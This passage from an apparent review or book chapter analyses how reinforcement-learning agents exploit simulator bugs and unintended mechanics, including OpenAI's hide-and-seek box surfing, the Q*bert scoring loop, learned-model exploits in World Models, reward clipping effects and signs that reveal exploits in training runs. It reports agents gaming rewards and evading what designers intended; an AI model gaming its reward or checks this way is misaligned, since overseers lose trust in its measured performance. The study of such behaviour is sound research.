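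The friction bound from the half-cheetah also applies to any robot on flat ground, because motors inside a body cannot accelerate its centre of mass without an outside force. If a simulated robot without jets or wheels on a track accelerates at more than μ$g$ for long, the simulator has created momentum, however natural the gait looks. A robot that stays below the bound may still exploit an error, because the test catches only large violations.

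### Simulators that learn from data

A good physics engine takes a lot of work to build, and some things, such as how cloth folds or tyres slip, are hard to describe with equations. Researchers therefore also train neural networks to predict what an environment will do next and use them as simulators. The definition of a bug exploit still applies, with the learned model as the faulty game and the real environment as the game the designer intended.

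Exploits of a learned simulator are easier to confirm, because someone can run the policy in the real environment and compare the results, but they are harder to fix. The simulator's predictions are somewhat wrong everywhere and badly wrong in situations its training data did not cover, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed this in 2018 with the shooting game Doom. As Dharna and colleagues describe it, their system had three parts. One network compressed each picture from the game into a short code. A second network, called M, kept a memory of earlier events and predicted the next code from the current one and the player's action. A small controller chose the actions. The researchers trained the controller by evolution, entirely inside M's predictions, where it achieved a high score.

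In early experiments, the controller found a way to move that kept the monsters from shooting, and in some simulated games they never fired a fireball. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. Players can't do this in the real game. In the simulated game, fireballs exist only in the predictions of the learned model M, which depend partly on the player's movements. Certain movements led M into situations unlike any in its training data, where it no longer predicted a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that such a policy will fail in the real game.

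"World Models" (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) also gives a reason why its controller could exploit errors in M, the learned simulator, so efficiently. The controller received M's internal memory as an input, along with a code for the current image. A person playing Doom sees only the screen, but the controller had access to the simulator's internal state and could learn how its actions changed it.

An agent can exploit errors in a learned model just by searching over many options, because the search favours those the model overestimates. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 routes, each worth 10 points, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the route with the highest estimate will look worth about 15 points, but it is still worth 10. A more thorough search, over 10,000 such routes, raises the average highest estimate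 to almost 18, but the chosen route's real value does not change.

The usual remedy is to collect more data from the real environment. Once the agent has tried the route that looked worth 15, the model learns that it is worth 10. PETS collected new data after every episode in HalfCheetah, which is why its agents did not end up with plans that worked only inside their own networks. But the "real" environment in that experiment was MuJoCo, itself a simulator. The new data corrected the networks wherever they differed from MuJoCo, and the networks also learned the errors that MuJoCo makes at high speed, because nothing in the training compared MuJoCo with a physical robot.

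More data also corrects errors unevenly. The agent is drawn to routes that the model overrates, and it discovers the mistake when it tries them. It may never try a route that the model underrates, so that error can persist indefinitely. Since overrating produces exploits and underrating only causes missed opportunities, more data at least tends to remove the more dangerous errors.

Another approach is to estimate where the model is unreliable and keep the agent out of those regions. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes methods that use an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree where they have seen enough data, but their predictions diverge where they have not, so the methods avoid relying on simulated experience from those regions. As more data comes in, the reliable region usually grows, and the agent can use more of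 the simulator.

The paper supports this with a hardware result from researchers who taught a small wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, to race. The ensemble replaced the physics engine, and the researchers used MuJoCo only for rendering. After 11 minutes of experience on the real robot, the learned policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans ahead with a nonlinear model of the robot. A policy that depended on large errors in the ensemble should have done badly on the real robot, so any remaining exploitation was probably mild. The comparison does not show how much of the success came from the uncertainty estimates, because the researchers did not race the same learner without them.

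## Box surfing in hide-and-seek, and when an unintended mechanic is a bug

Researchers who suspect that a policy exploits a learned simulator can run it in the real environment and compare. When the seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek began riding around on boxes, nobody could make such a comparison, because OpenAI had invented the game's world and its rules of movement. The World Economic Forum (2019) presented this surfing as an unintended feature of the game world, while Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. Choosing between these descriptions requires some detail about the game and a definition of "bug".

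### The rules of the game

Baker and colleagues place one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with two ramps, three to nine boxes and a random layout of fixed walls and rooms. At least three of the boxes are long, so they can serve as portable walls. Agents can push themselves along the floor, turn on the spot, and grab or lock objects that are close to them and in front of them. A grabbed object stays bound to the agent until the agent lets go, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

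The first 96 of an episode's 240 steps are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and both teams' rewards are zero. After that, each team receives +1 or −1 per step. Hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 remaining steps finish with 144 points, and the seekers finish with −144. Neither team earns points for touching a box or building a shelter.

The agents learn by self-play, training against each other rather than a fixed opponent. They share one set of network parameters, but each acts only on its own observations. Since one team's gain is the other's loss, a trick that helps the seekers also gives the hiders an incentive to learn to counter it. The Q\*bert agent had no opponent learning to counter its scoring loop.

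### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues distinguish six stages. The figures in the table are sums of their timings, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | What the agents newly do | Total episodes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee, seekers chase | from the start |
| Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 |
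| Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | 110 |
| Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort | 380 |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 |

These timings are approximate. Quanta Magazine reports that surfing began after almost 390 million games, and in one of Baker and colleagues' comparisons, ramp defence took 132 million.

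According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the researchers, who had predicted that the agents would chase, hide and build forts. Baker and colleagues believed that ramp defence would be the last stage because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool, and for the next 270 million episodes they appeared to be right.

Locking a ramp stopped the seekers from moving it to the fort, but they could still bring a box to it and climb the ramp.

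### How a seeker rides a box

To box surf, a seeker drags an unlocked box up against the locked ramp, climbs the ramp and jumps onto the box. It needs the ramp because the boxes are too high to climb from the floor. It then grabs the box it is standing on and pushes itself toward the hiders' fort, moving the box with it. When it reaches the edge of the fort, it jumps inside.

A child could not do this, because a child on a box can push only against the box. If the child pushes the box backward with a force $F$, the box pushes the child forward with an equal force. The two forces cancel for the child and box together, so they stay where they are, apart from a little jerky shuffling.

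The simulated agent does not push against anything. The program applies a force to its body and no opposite force to any other body, as if the agent carried a small rocket. While the agent grips the box, the two move as one body. If the agent has mass $m$, the box has mass $M$ and the floor resists with friction $f$, their acceleration $a$ follows from

$$(m + M)\,a = F - f.$$

The box therefore slides whenever the agent's force is greater than the friction under their combined weight.

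Box surfing combines the force agents use to cross the floor with the grip they use to drag boxes, and the program carries out both as its designers specified. Baker and colleagues did not require an agent to be touching the ground to push itself. Requiring ground contact, or preventing agents from gripping a box while standing on it, would have prevented surfing.

Surfing may conflict with only one written rule, that agents can grab only objects in front of them, because a surfing agent grabs the box it is standing on. It is unclear how "in front" applies when part of a large box extends ahead of the agent.

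The hiders responded by trying to lock every box during the preparation phase, but this only partly worked. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned this defence. Baker and colleagues think this was because one or two hiders often ran out of time before locking everything. Surfing therefore remained worthwhile for the seekers against small teams.

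### Hiders who ran away and ramps that left the arena

In a post about the project, OpenAI describes some surprising behaviours and remarks that agents often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists four examples from the post: box surfing, hiders running away for ever, hiders removing ramps from the play area, and seekers launching themselves into the air.

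The hiders ran away in the early, unbounded version of the playground. The "wall" they carried off in Dharna and colleagues' account was probably one of the long boxes, since Packt Hub's version mentions a box. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, whereas according to Packt Hub they learned to run away only in rare cases. Both can be true if the hiders discovered the trick in few training runs but were unbeatable in those runs.

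An experiment by Baker and colleagues suggests that the number of agents also mattered. In an arena without walls, with one hider against one seeker and random starting positions, training reached only two stages, and the hiders ran away using boxes as moving shields. With one to three agents on each team in the same arena, training reached four stages.

Along with the walls, Baker and colleagues added a penalty of −10 for an agent that goes too far outside a square 18 metres wide. A penalty of this size only makes sense if it applies at every step. A hider that escapes from view gains 2 points a step, because its reward changes from −1 to +1, so it would make up for a single penalty in five steps. With the penalty applied at every step, running away yields 1 − 10 = −9 per step, which is worse than the −1 for staying inside the square in full view of a seeker.

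Baker and colleagues randomly varied the arena between games, including whether it had exterior walls, so in some games the penalty was presumably the only thing that kept the agents in. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case the agents got past the walls, but it probably did more than that.

The hiders removed ramps by pushing them into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, until they passed through the wall. This is a better defence than locking, because a seeker can still use a locked ramp at the edge of the arena to get onto a box. If both ramps are outside the arena, the seekers can neither jump into a fort nor surf. MuJoCo's soft contacts made the trick possible. Quanta Magazine's statement that the simulator prevents impossibilities such as walking through walls is true only of ordinary pushes.

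In a second, simpler version of the arena, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for bringing an object outside. The penalty removes the motive for pushing ramps out, but it does not change the physics that lets objects pass through walls. Hiders in this version also could not lock ramps. Instead, they pulled the ramp into their own room and then blocked the doors with boxes.

Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. This may have been an error in the simulated contact, or the ramp may have worked like a ski jump, turning forward speed into height. The height of the jump would distinguish the two. An agent moving at 3 metres a second has enough energy to rise $3^2/(2 \times 9.8)$, or about 0.46 metres, plus whatever its own push adds while it is on the ramp. If seekers rose much higher than that, the contact must have supplied the extra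 energy.

### A humanoid that moved without its feet

The humanoid that slid along the floor came from a search for variety. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a whole collection of good gaits that differ from one another, not a single best one. They described each gait by how much of the time each foot spends on the ground,

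$$m_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \delta_i(s_t),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if foot $i$ touches the ground in state $s_t$ and 0 if it does not, and $T$ is the length of the episode. Two feet give two numbers between 0 and 1, which place the gait on a square grid. In one jumping gait, for example, the left foot is on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

The method searches for the best gait of each kind to fill the matching cell of the grid, using the usual score for forward progress and stability with little use of energy. It ranks new policies by how much they improve the collection, and an empty cell starts with a low score to beat. If that score is 0, a clumsy gait worth 1,000 points that lands in an empty cell counts for twice as much as a fast gait that raises a filled cell from 5,000 to 5,500. The method therefore rewards novelty, but it also rewards success at the task, because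 within each cell it favors the gait that scores higher. Dharna and colleagues write that it rewards novelty instead of success.

With the rule about falls switched off, the search filled the corner of the grid near zero, which Batra and colleagues had expected to stay empty. They report that the humanoid immediately fell over and then glided forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

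A real body can move in a similar way. In one floor exercise, people sit with their legs stretched out and "walk" forward on alternating hips. The humanoid may have gone faster than a real body could, for instance if the simulated floor gave too little friction during the glide and too much during the push. The published story gives no speed, so we can't use the friction bound to tell whether it did. Batra and colleagues used Brax, a simulator that runs many copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Running the same policy in another engine would be a reasonable check.

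### Four tests for a bug

People call a behaviour a bug for at least four reasons, and each suggests a test. Under the specification test, a behaviour is a bug if it departs from the written description of the game. Under the expectation test, it is a bug if it departs from what the designers thought would happen. Under the simulated-laws test, it is a bug if it breaks the laws the simulated world is supposed to obey. Under the retention test, it is a bug if the designers would remove it after seeing it.

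| Behaviour | Departs from the written specification | Departs from the designers' expectation | Breaks the world's own laws | Designers would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | No | Yes | No | The team gave mixed signals |
| Ramps pushed through walls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q\*bert scoring loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Humanoid on its hips | No | Yes | Probably not | Depends on which designers |

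The ramp trick and the Q\*bert loop count as bugs under all four tests, though the retention test is slightly uncertain for Q\*bert because nobody has published the view of the home version's programmer. Surfing and the humanoid case clearly count as bugs only under the expectation test.

The expectation test is too broad on its own. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that broke a convention players learn from a young age. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was legal and helped to win the game, and no one would call it a bug.

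Baker and colleagues were similarly surprised by a variant of hide-and-seek in which seekers earned points for collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. The hiders used only the preparation phase and their ability to push things, both of which worked as described.

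Expectations also differ between people and change over time. Under this test, a team that had not thought of fort building would have to call the forts a bug. After the first run in which seekers surfed, surfing was no longer unexpected, although the program and the behaviour had not changed. The test needs a fixed date, such as the day the designers finished the environment, and even then it measures what the designers foresaw more than how the software works.

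The specification test has the opposite weakness, because it does not count behavior as a bug if the designers forgot to write a rule against it. Surfing passes because no rule covers riding on boxes. The hiders who ran away forever also pass, because no rule in the early version required them to stay in the playground. The test works best when a game has a fairly complete written description, as in Q\*bert, whose manual states that a new pyramid follows a finished one.

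Whether the ramp trick is a bug may also depend on which document counts as the specification. Baker and colleagues describe the arena's walls as immovable, which an ordinary reader would take to mean solid, so by their description a ramp that passes through a wall is a fault. But MuJoCo's documentation states that contacts are soft, so the trick is consistent with the engine's specification. The game's description is the better standard here because the people who specified the game were describing an arena for agents, not a method for computing contact forces.

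The simulated-laws test similarly requires choosing what counts as a law. If the laws of a simulated world are the equations in its code, no behaviour can break them, because the program always follows its code. The laws have to be more general statements that the code is meant to implement. Hide-and-seek has at least two: solid bodies do not pass through each other, and agents move by applying a force to themselves. The ramp trick breaks the first law, while surfing follows from the second.

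In a tweet announcing the results, reproduced by The Sociable, OpenAI said the agents used tools to "break our simulated physics". That is accurate for the ramps but not for surfing. Surfing violates real-world physics, but so does the agents' ordinary movement, because they move across the floor without pushing against it. An objection to surfing on physical grounds would therefore apply to walking too.

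The retention test produces the least consistent results, even when the same people apply it. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but that it was "exciting" when it happened. In its post, OpenAI presented the six strategies as the main result and said the team had not known its environment supported some of them. The researchers also left surfing in the environment they published. Yet in their paper's discussion section, Baker and colleagues list surfing alongside the endless running and the exploits of inaccurate physics, and they call for research on generating environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

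These statements are easier to reconcile if the researchers had two goals. They wanted to show that competition keeps producing new strategies, and surfing supports that claim. They also wanted the strategies to resemble what people and animals do in a physical world, and surfing is useless to any robot that has to push off from the ground. In the humanoid example, the conflicting goals belong to different designers. Batra and colleagues removed the fall rule because they were curious about unusual gaits, so the glide on the hips was a success for them, but anyone using the benchmark to develop a walking robot would put the rule back.

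A bug exploit, as defined earlier, needs a fault in the implementation, which the specification and simulated-laws tests check for. By that standard, the ramp trick and the Q\*bert loop are bug exploits, while surfing is an unintended mechanic, a behaviour that the rules allow as written but that nobody foresaw. Dharna and colleagues are therefore probably wrong to describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator. The explanation they quote from OpenAI attributes it to the way agents move, which Baker and colleagues designed, and not to the engine. The humanoid's behaviour also looks like an unintended mechanic, but this is less certain because a fault in the simulated friction could still turn up.

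The retention test is for deciding whether to change the environment, which is a separate question from whether a behaviour is a bug. Designers may remove a behaviour that involves no bug, as Baker and colleagues did with the running, and may leave a harmless bug in place.

### Whether unforeseen mechanics are legitimate play

Some people would go further and treat even the bugs as legitimate. On this view, the rules of a video game are whatever the program does, and a player who finds an unusual way to score has played well.

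The behavior of human players gives this considerable support. Owners of the old Atari console tried to repeat the Q\*bert loop themselves. In the fighting game *Street Fighter II* (1991), players learned to link attacks so quickly that the opponent could not block in between. The developers had not designed the game around these combinations, but a later edition awarded bonus points for them, and they became central to the genre. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, use glitches to skip whole levels, and their audiences admire them for it.

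Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) make a related argument in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post. They write that an Atari benchmark is meant to measure whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the agent uses a loophole, and finding one is even a good sign. A researcher who disqualified every strange solution might also disqualify a future move as inventive as AlphaGo's.

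Another reason to consider surfing fair play is that the other team could counter it. The hiders locked the boxes, and the contest moved on to a further stage. Endless running had no counter, since a seeker that starts 96 steps late has little chance of catching a hider on an unlimited floor, and the one-against-one games without walls progressed no further. By this criterion, a mechanic is worth keeping in a competitive game if it leads to new play, whether or not anyone intended it. The criterion would count against the ramp trick even if MuJoCo's walls were soft on purpose, because a seeker without ramps has no obvious counter.

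But the habits of human players support a narrower conclusion than the one above, because speedrunners commonly rank runs with and without glitches separately. They accept both as achievements but don't compare the times, because the runs require different skills. A reader who sees only an average Q\*bert score can't tell the two apart, and may well take a million points as evidence of skill at changing the colours of cubes.

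People who use glitches can usually play the game without them too. The Q\*bert policy that found the scoring loop had learned little else, and it scored very little whenever the loop did not start.

It is also doubtful that the later stages of hide-and-seek taught the agents anything more general. Baker and colleagues took policies from each of the six stages and trained them further on separate tasks, such as moving boxes to marked places or building a shelter around a post. Performance depended little on which stage a policy came from, and policies from before any tool use did about as well as later ones. However, memory and navigation did improve. On a task that required locking a box and returning to the starting point, policies from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. In these tests, the strategies with boxes and ramps, including surfing, did not lead to a detectable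 broader skill at handling objects.

Krakovna and colleagues do not defend loopholes in general. In one of their examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. This shows that the algorithm can raise its reward, but it is no use to someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum from this one to AlphaGo's move, and they know of no objective way to separate the desirable from the undesirable.

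Some disputes about what counts as a bug may be easy to settle, because anyone can check a recording to see whether a ramp passed through a wall or whether the next pyramid appeared in Q\*bert. The disagreement about box surfing is different, because everyone accepts the same account of how it works. Someone who studies competition between learning agents has good reason to keep it, while someone who wants skills for a physical robot has good reason to require that agents push off from the ground.

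## Which kinds of search find bugs

Even when exploiting a bug would earn more reward, an agent learns to do it only if its search produces the exploit by accident at least once and the update that follows makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Learning methods differ a great deal at both steps.

### Stumbling on the exploit

Suppose that every episode has the same small chance $p$ of containing the exploit. The chance that it turns up at least once in $n$ episodes is

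$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If the chance $p$ of finding the exploit in one episode is one in 100 million, a run of one million episodes has about a 1% chance of finding it. A run of 380 million, the number after which box surfing appeared in hide-and-seek, has about a 98% chance. A behaviour that looks impossible in a small experiment can be close to certain in a large one with the same software and learning rule.

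The value of $p$ here is invented, and in real training it changes. Seekers had little reason to surf until the hiders began to lock the ramps away, at about 110 million episodes. If we count only the 270 million episodes after that, the chance drops to 93%. Agents also often need some skill at the intended game before they can exploit a bug. In Q\*bert, the scoring loop starts after the first pyramid, so $p$ is zero for an agent that cannot finish that pyramid.

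The Q\*bert runs fit this pattern. None of the three policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved early in training ever scored more than 8,000 points, so the loop must have entered the successful policy later. They also searched far less than the hide-and-seek team, reporting at most thousands of updates per run. A run of 3,000 updates, with 798 episodes each, would have played about 2.4 million episodes, less than 1% of the 380 million in hide-and-seek. The glitch was probably easier to find because it is so close to ordinary play. The agent only has to keep hopping, with the right timing, as a round ends.

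Some search methods are more likely to find an exploit because they save their progress. Suppose an exploit takes five correct moves in a row, and random play gets each one right one time in 40. A search that always starts from the beginning succeeds once in $40^5$ attempts, or about 100 million. A search that saves the game after each correct move needs about 40 attempts per move, or 200 in all. Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of saved states, works roughly this way, though it also spends many attempts on states that don't lead to an exploit.

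In a robotics experiment by Ecoffet and colleagues, a simulated arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. They trained a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), five times per shelf for a billion frames each time, and it never earned a reward. Go-Explore's search reliably found a way to reach every shelf within 20 million frames. The task had no known bug, but PPO would be just as unlikely to find a bug that gives a reward only after a long sequence of correct moves.

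An agent has to pass a million points in Montezuma's Revenge to reach the score rollover bug. The best earlier average score that Ecoffet and colleagues list under the same test conditions is 11,618, so agents at that level could not have found the bug in any number of episodes.

Searches that reward novelty are limited in a different way, because they favor a bug only if it changes something that the program counts. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the hide-and-seek world without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. When the program counted only the boxes' positions, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less, presumably because almost any small change now counted as new.

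### Keeping what the search has found

Go-Explore's archive can preserve an exploit after a single success, because it stores any full sequence of actions that reaches a new situation or improves on the sequence stored for a known one.

The evolution strategy in the Q\*bert experiment loses exploits more easily. In each iteration it tests 798 slightly different copies of the policy network and moves the policy toward a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy gets a weight of about 8%, so if only that copy finds a glitch, the policy moves only about 8% of the way toward it, while the other 49 push the policy in unrelated directions. The glitch will usually be lost unless more copies find it again in the next iterations. The method therefore favours exploits that many slightly different networks can perform. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite an argument from related work that evolution strategies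 improve a whole cloud of networks instead of a single one.

PPO, which also trained the hide-and-seek agents, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and makes actions more likely if they turn out better than predicted. Luck and the other agents' behaviour add noise to this comparison, so PPO averages over a large batch of experience. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a batch a quarter of the size has about twice the error. If an exploit appears only a few times in a batch, its effect on the update may be lost in the noise.

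Baker and colleagues measured how batch size affected the time agents took to reach ramp defence, the fourth stage. With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps, the agents needed 34 hours. Halving the batch to 32,000 made little difference to the number of episodes needed. At 16,000 and 8,000, training never converged. In runs that never reached ramp defence, the seekers would have had no reason to surf, though the experiment did not directly measure surfing, which came much later.

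The information given to the critic also mattered. By default, the critic received the entire state of the game, including objects hidden from the agent. When Baker and colleagues limited it to what the agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of compute never progressed past ramp use. The agents had the same bodies and possible moves in both cases. The better-informed critic probably helped by distinguishing good moves from lucky ones.

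### What the learner counts as a good episode

Whether an update preserves an exploit also depends on how the researchers define the return. In the Q\*bert runs, it matters that scores were undiscounted, rewards were unclipped, episodes spanned several lives, and networks always took their highest-rated action.

Discounting hides exploits that take too long to set up, and the discount factor determines how long is too long. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away is nearly worthless, while at 0.999 it keeps about 37% of its value. Ecoffet and colleagues used 0.99 to train one version of Go-Explore and 0.999 to train the other version's final Atari policies, so the same preparation could be worthless to one learner and worthwhile to the other. Whole-episode scoring doesn't discount later rewards, and the Q\*bert loop raises the total quickly. It averages about 39 points a step, so within 430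 steps it earns as much as the next-best run of the same method scored in a whole game.

**Reward clipping** changes which faults pay best. Take an invented game with one honest strategy and two bugs, and a wrapper that replaces each reward with its sign:

| Behaviour | Raw points per 100 steps | Clipped reward per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest play: a 1,000-point item every 50 steps | 2,000 | 2 |
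| Bug A: 10 points at every step | 1,000 | 100 |
| Bug B: 5,000 points every 100 steps | 5,000 | 1 |

A learner with raw rewards prefers bug B and has no reason to use bug A. With clipped rewards, bug A is worth fifty times as much as honest play, and bug B is worth less than honest play. Clipping therefore does not protect against exploits in general. Ecoffet and colleagues note that clipping also overemphasises small rewards in honest play, and they scaled each game's rewards instead.

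Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that using raw rewards led their agents to concentrate on the most valuable events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the mother ship appears only periodically, and the best agent hit it every time. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where the enemies appear and eliminated them for points, but it couldn't tell when the invincibility had run out.

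Whether an episode ends when the agent loses a life affects exploits that involve dying. In Q\*bert, an agent can jump off the pyramid to kill Coily and collect 500 points. If the wrapper ends the episode at each lost life, the agent scores nothing afterwards. If the episode continues, it can repeat the trick. But if players are right that this jump does not cost a life, a wrapper that tracks the lives counter would not end the episode, and the agent could repeat the trick under either rule.

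**Deterministic play** makes it easier to repeat exploits that depend on exact timing. A network that always takes its highest-rated action will repeat a lucky sequence perfectly whenever the game starts the same way. An agent that picks its actions at random from a learned distribution, as PPO agents do during training, has to get every decision right again. If an exploit takes 20 decisions and the agent makes each one correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of its attempts. Sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, make exact sequences similarly unreliable for every agent.

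### Whether stronger optimizers exploit more

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their collection that designers can rely less on the usual constraints as an optimizer becomes more capable. The calculation above gives this some support, because more episodes and better searches reach rarer events.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of different capability, for example with larger networks or longer training, in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. But the flaws were in the rewards, not in the game software, and the flawed reward was available to every agent from the start of training, whereas a bug may give no reward until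 an agent happens to trigger it. The study is therefore mostly evidence about the second step, the strengthening of behaviour that already earns reward.

The NetHack hallucination exploit is relevant to the first step. Earlier algorithms tested on the Oracle task had not found this loophole. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the reward derived from a language model made the search more powerful, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. That is plausible, but rewording the prompt alone made the exploit disappear. The learner was equally strong in both cases, but the extra reward steered it toward different parts of the game.

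The Q\*bert result is also some evidence against the claim, because the method that found the loop was not a strong optimizer. In Seaquest, most of its runs settled on diving to the bottom of the sea and firing left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, its agents kept to the middle of the road, accelerated and bounced off rival cars. In Pong, which the researchers had chosen as a simple game, one of its three runs ended with an average score of −9.8, which means it mostly lost.

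The simple method was also not clearly stronger than OpenAI's evolution strategy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared it with their own version of that strategy in 24 pairs of runs over eight games. The simple method did significantly better in nine pairs, OpenAI's did significantly better in seven, and eight were ties. Only the simple method's reported runs include the million-point loop, so two optimizers of about equal strength can find different bugs. Strength is also hard to measure on one scale. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention work at Uber in which plain random search outperformed carefully designed learning algorithms on some Atari games.

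An agent can also abandon an exploit as it becomes more competent. The Minecraft agent that collected rewards for items it had not crafted could not go on to get more valuable ones. Dharna and colleagues report that this did not happen when training started from a model that had learned from the first few minutes of human games, in which people reliably craft the basic tools. They infer that an agent that can already reach the more valuable items will abandon the shortcut, because it lowers the agent's total reward. They did not measure agents taking up the shortcut and then dropping it.

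Some invented numbers make the inference easier to assess. Let the honest route be a chain of eleven items worth 1 point each, where each item requires the one before, and let the agent succeed at each link with probability $s$. Its expected score is

$$s + s^2 + \dots + s^{11}.$$

Suppose a bug opens a shortcut that gives 2 points and leads to no further points. For an agent with skill $s = 0.5$, the intended route is worth about 1 point, so the agent takes the shortcut. At $s = 0.9$ the intended route is worth about 6.2 points, so the agent takes that instead. The two routes are equal when $s$ is about two thirds. The better optimizer exploits the bug less in this example because each agent takes the route that gives the most points at its skill level.

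Greater skill can make honest play more attractive than an exploit that gives a limited number of points. If the bug gives points without end, as in Q\*bert, this happens only when honest play can keep up with the exploit within the episode limit. Greater strength therefore has at least two opposing effects, because it brings more exploits within reach but also raises the score that an exploit has to beat. Which effect dominates depends on the bugs in the particular game, and a designer usually doesn't know what those are.

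### How often training runs into a bug

The published cases cannot establish how common this behaviour is. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers, chosen because the behaviour was surprising. They write that unexpected behaviours are commonplace in modern AI, which may well be true, but they don't count the training runs in which nothing unexpected happened. For example, 100 stories could come from 100,000 runs if one run in 1,000 produced a story, or from 1,000 runs if one in ten did.

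Even the best-documented case gives a poor estimate of how often runs find a bug. One of the three Q\*bert runs in the results table found the loop, and a standard 95% confidence interval for one success in three runs is about 1% to 91%. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also tried six values for the number of selected copies before fixing it at 50, with three runs each, for a total of 18 runs per game. If none of the other 15 runs found the loop, the rate would be about 6%. They do not say how many of the 18 found it.

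Runs that find no exploit would be worth reporting because they put an upper limit on $p$, the chance of an exploit appearing in an episode. If an exploit does not appear in $n$ episodes and $p$ is constant, then $p$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 2.4 million episodes, the limit is one in 800,000. It applies only to that learner in that game, and a search with an archive or a larger batch might have found the same bug in a few hours.

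Hide-and-seek comes closest to showing how often agents find an exploit. Baker and colleagues list seven versions of the training setup, with more or less variation between games, and how many stages of strategy each reached. The three versions with walls and starting positions that changed from game to game reached all six stages, including surfing, while the four without walls did not. Surfing appeared even with one agent per team and a fixed set of seven boxes. It was therefore not limited to a single run, but seven versions that one team chose for a different purpose are little evidence of how often agents find such tricks in other environments.

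## How exploits are noticed and repaired

A training run with no reported exploit is evidence that the agent didn't use one only if somebody checked what the agent was doing. The learning curve, the usual record of training, helps little with that check.

### Why the learning curve looks healthy

A learning curve plots average return against the amount of training. An exploit raises the return, so the curve climbs as it would if the agent were learning the game. In the StarCraft benchmark, returns rose while the agents were learning to leave the battle. Machado and colleagues warn that a score does not necessarily indicate progress, because in some games an agent can maximise it by collecting small rewards in a loop.

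Averaging scores across runs can further hide an exploit. Suppose four of five runs end at 10,000 points and the fifth finds a bug worth 500,000. The mean is 108,000, which no run scored, and the median is 10,000, the same as if no run had found the bug. A plot of all five runs would show the fifth run's unusual score.

Four signs are worth looking for in the individual runs.

A sudden jump in score is the most obvious sign of an exploit, since an agent can get the full reward from a repeatable bug as soon as it can trigger it. But scores can also jump during legitimate learning, especially in games with rare rewards, and unstable learning can produce a spike. Machado and colleagues show a simple learner that reached a high score early in Centipede and then lost it, which they attribute to instability.

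A large spread in scores across evaluations of one policy is a more specific sign of an exploit. For the Q\*bert policy that found the scoring loop, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. The shape of the spread matters more than its size, since two separate clusters of scores suggest an event that happens in some runs and not in others. Exploits that work every time don't produce this spread.

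A score higher than the rules permit is the strongest sign of an exploit, but only some games have a known maximum. A Pong player can score at most 21 points. In Pitfall!, the maximum is 112,000 according to Ecoffet and colleagues, so a score of 150,000 would prove that either the game or the stated maximum was wrong. The best Pitfall! run that Mhammedi and Cohan report averaged 105,589, which is below that maximum. Montezuma's Revenge has no such maximum, so researchers have to check the sequence of rewards instead, for example for long runs of identical amounts.

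The last sign of an exploit is a recording that looks wrong. Nobody can watch a whole training run, so the choice of episodes matters. If an exploit occurs in a quarter of episodes, ten random recordings have a 94% chance of including it. If it occurs in one in a hundred, the chance is only about 10%. Watching the highest-scoring episodes is a better use of time. The viewer also has to know the game well. Salimans and Chen did not know that the key in Montezuma's Revenge comes back, even though they had played the game.

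### Sticky actions and the Brute

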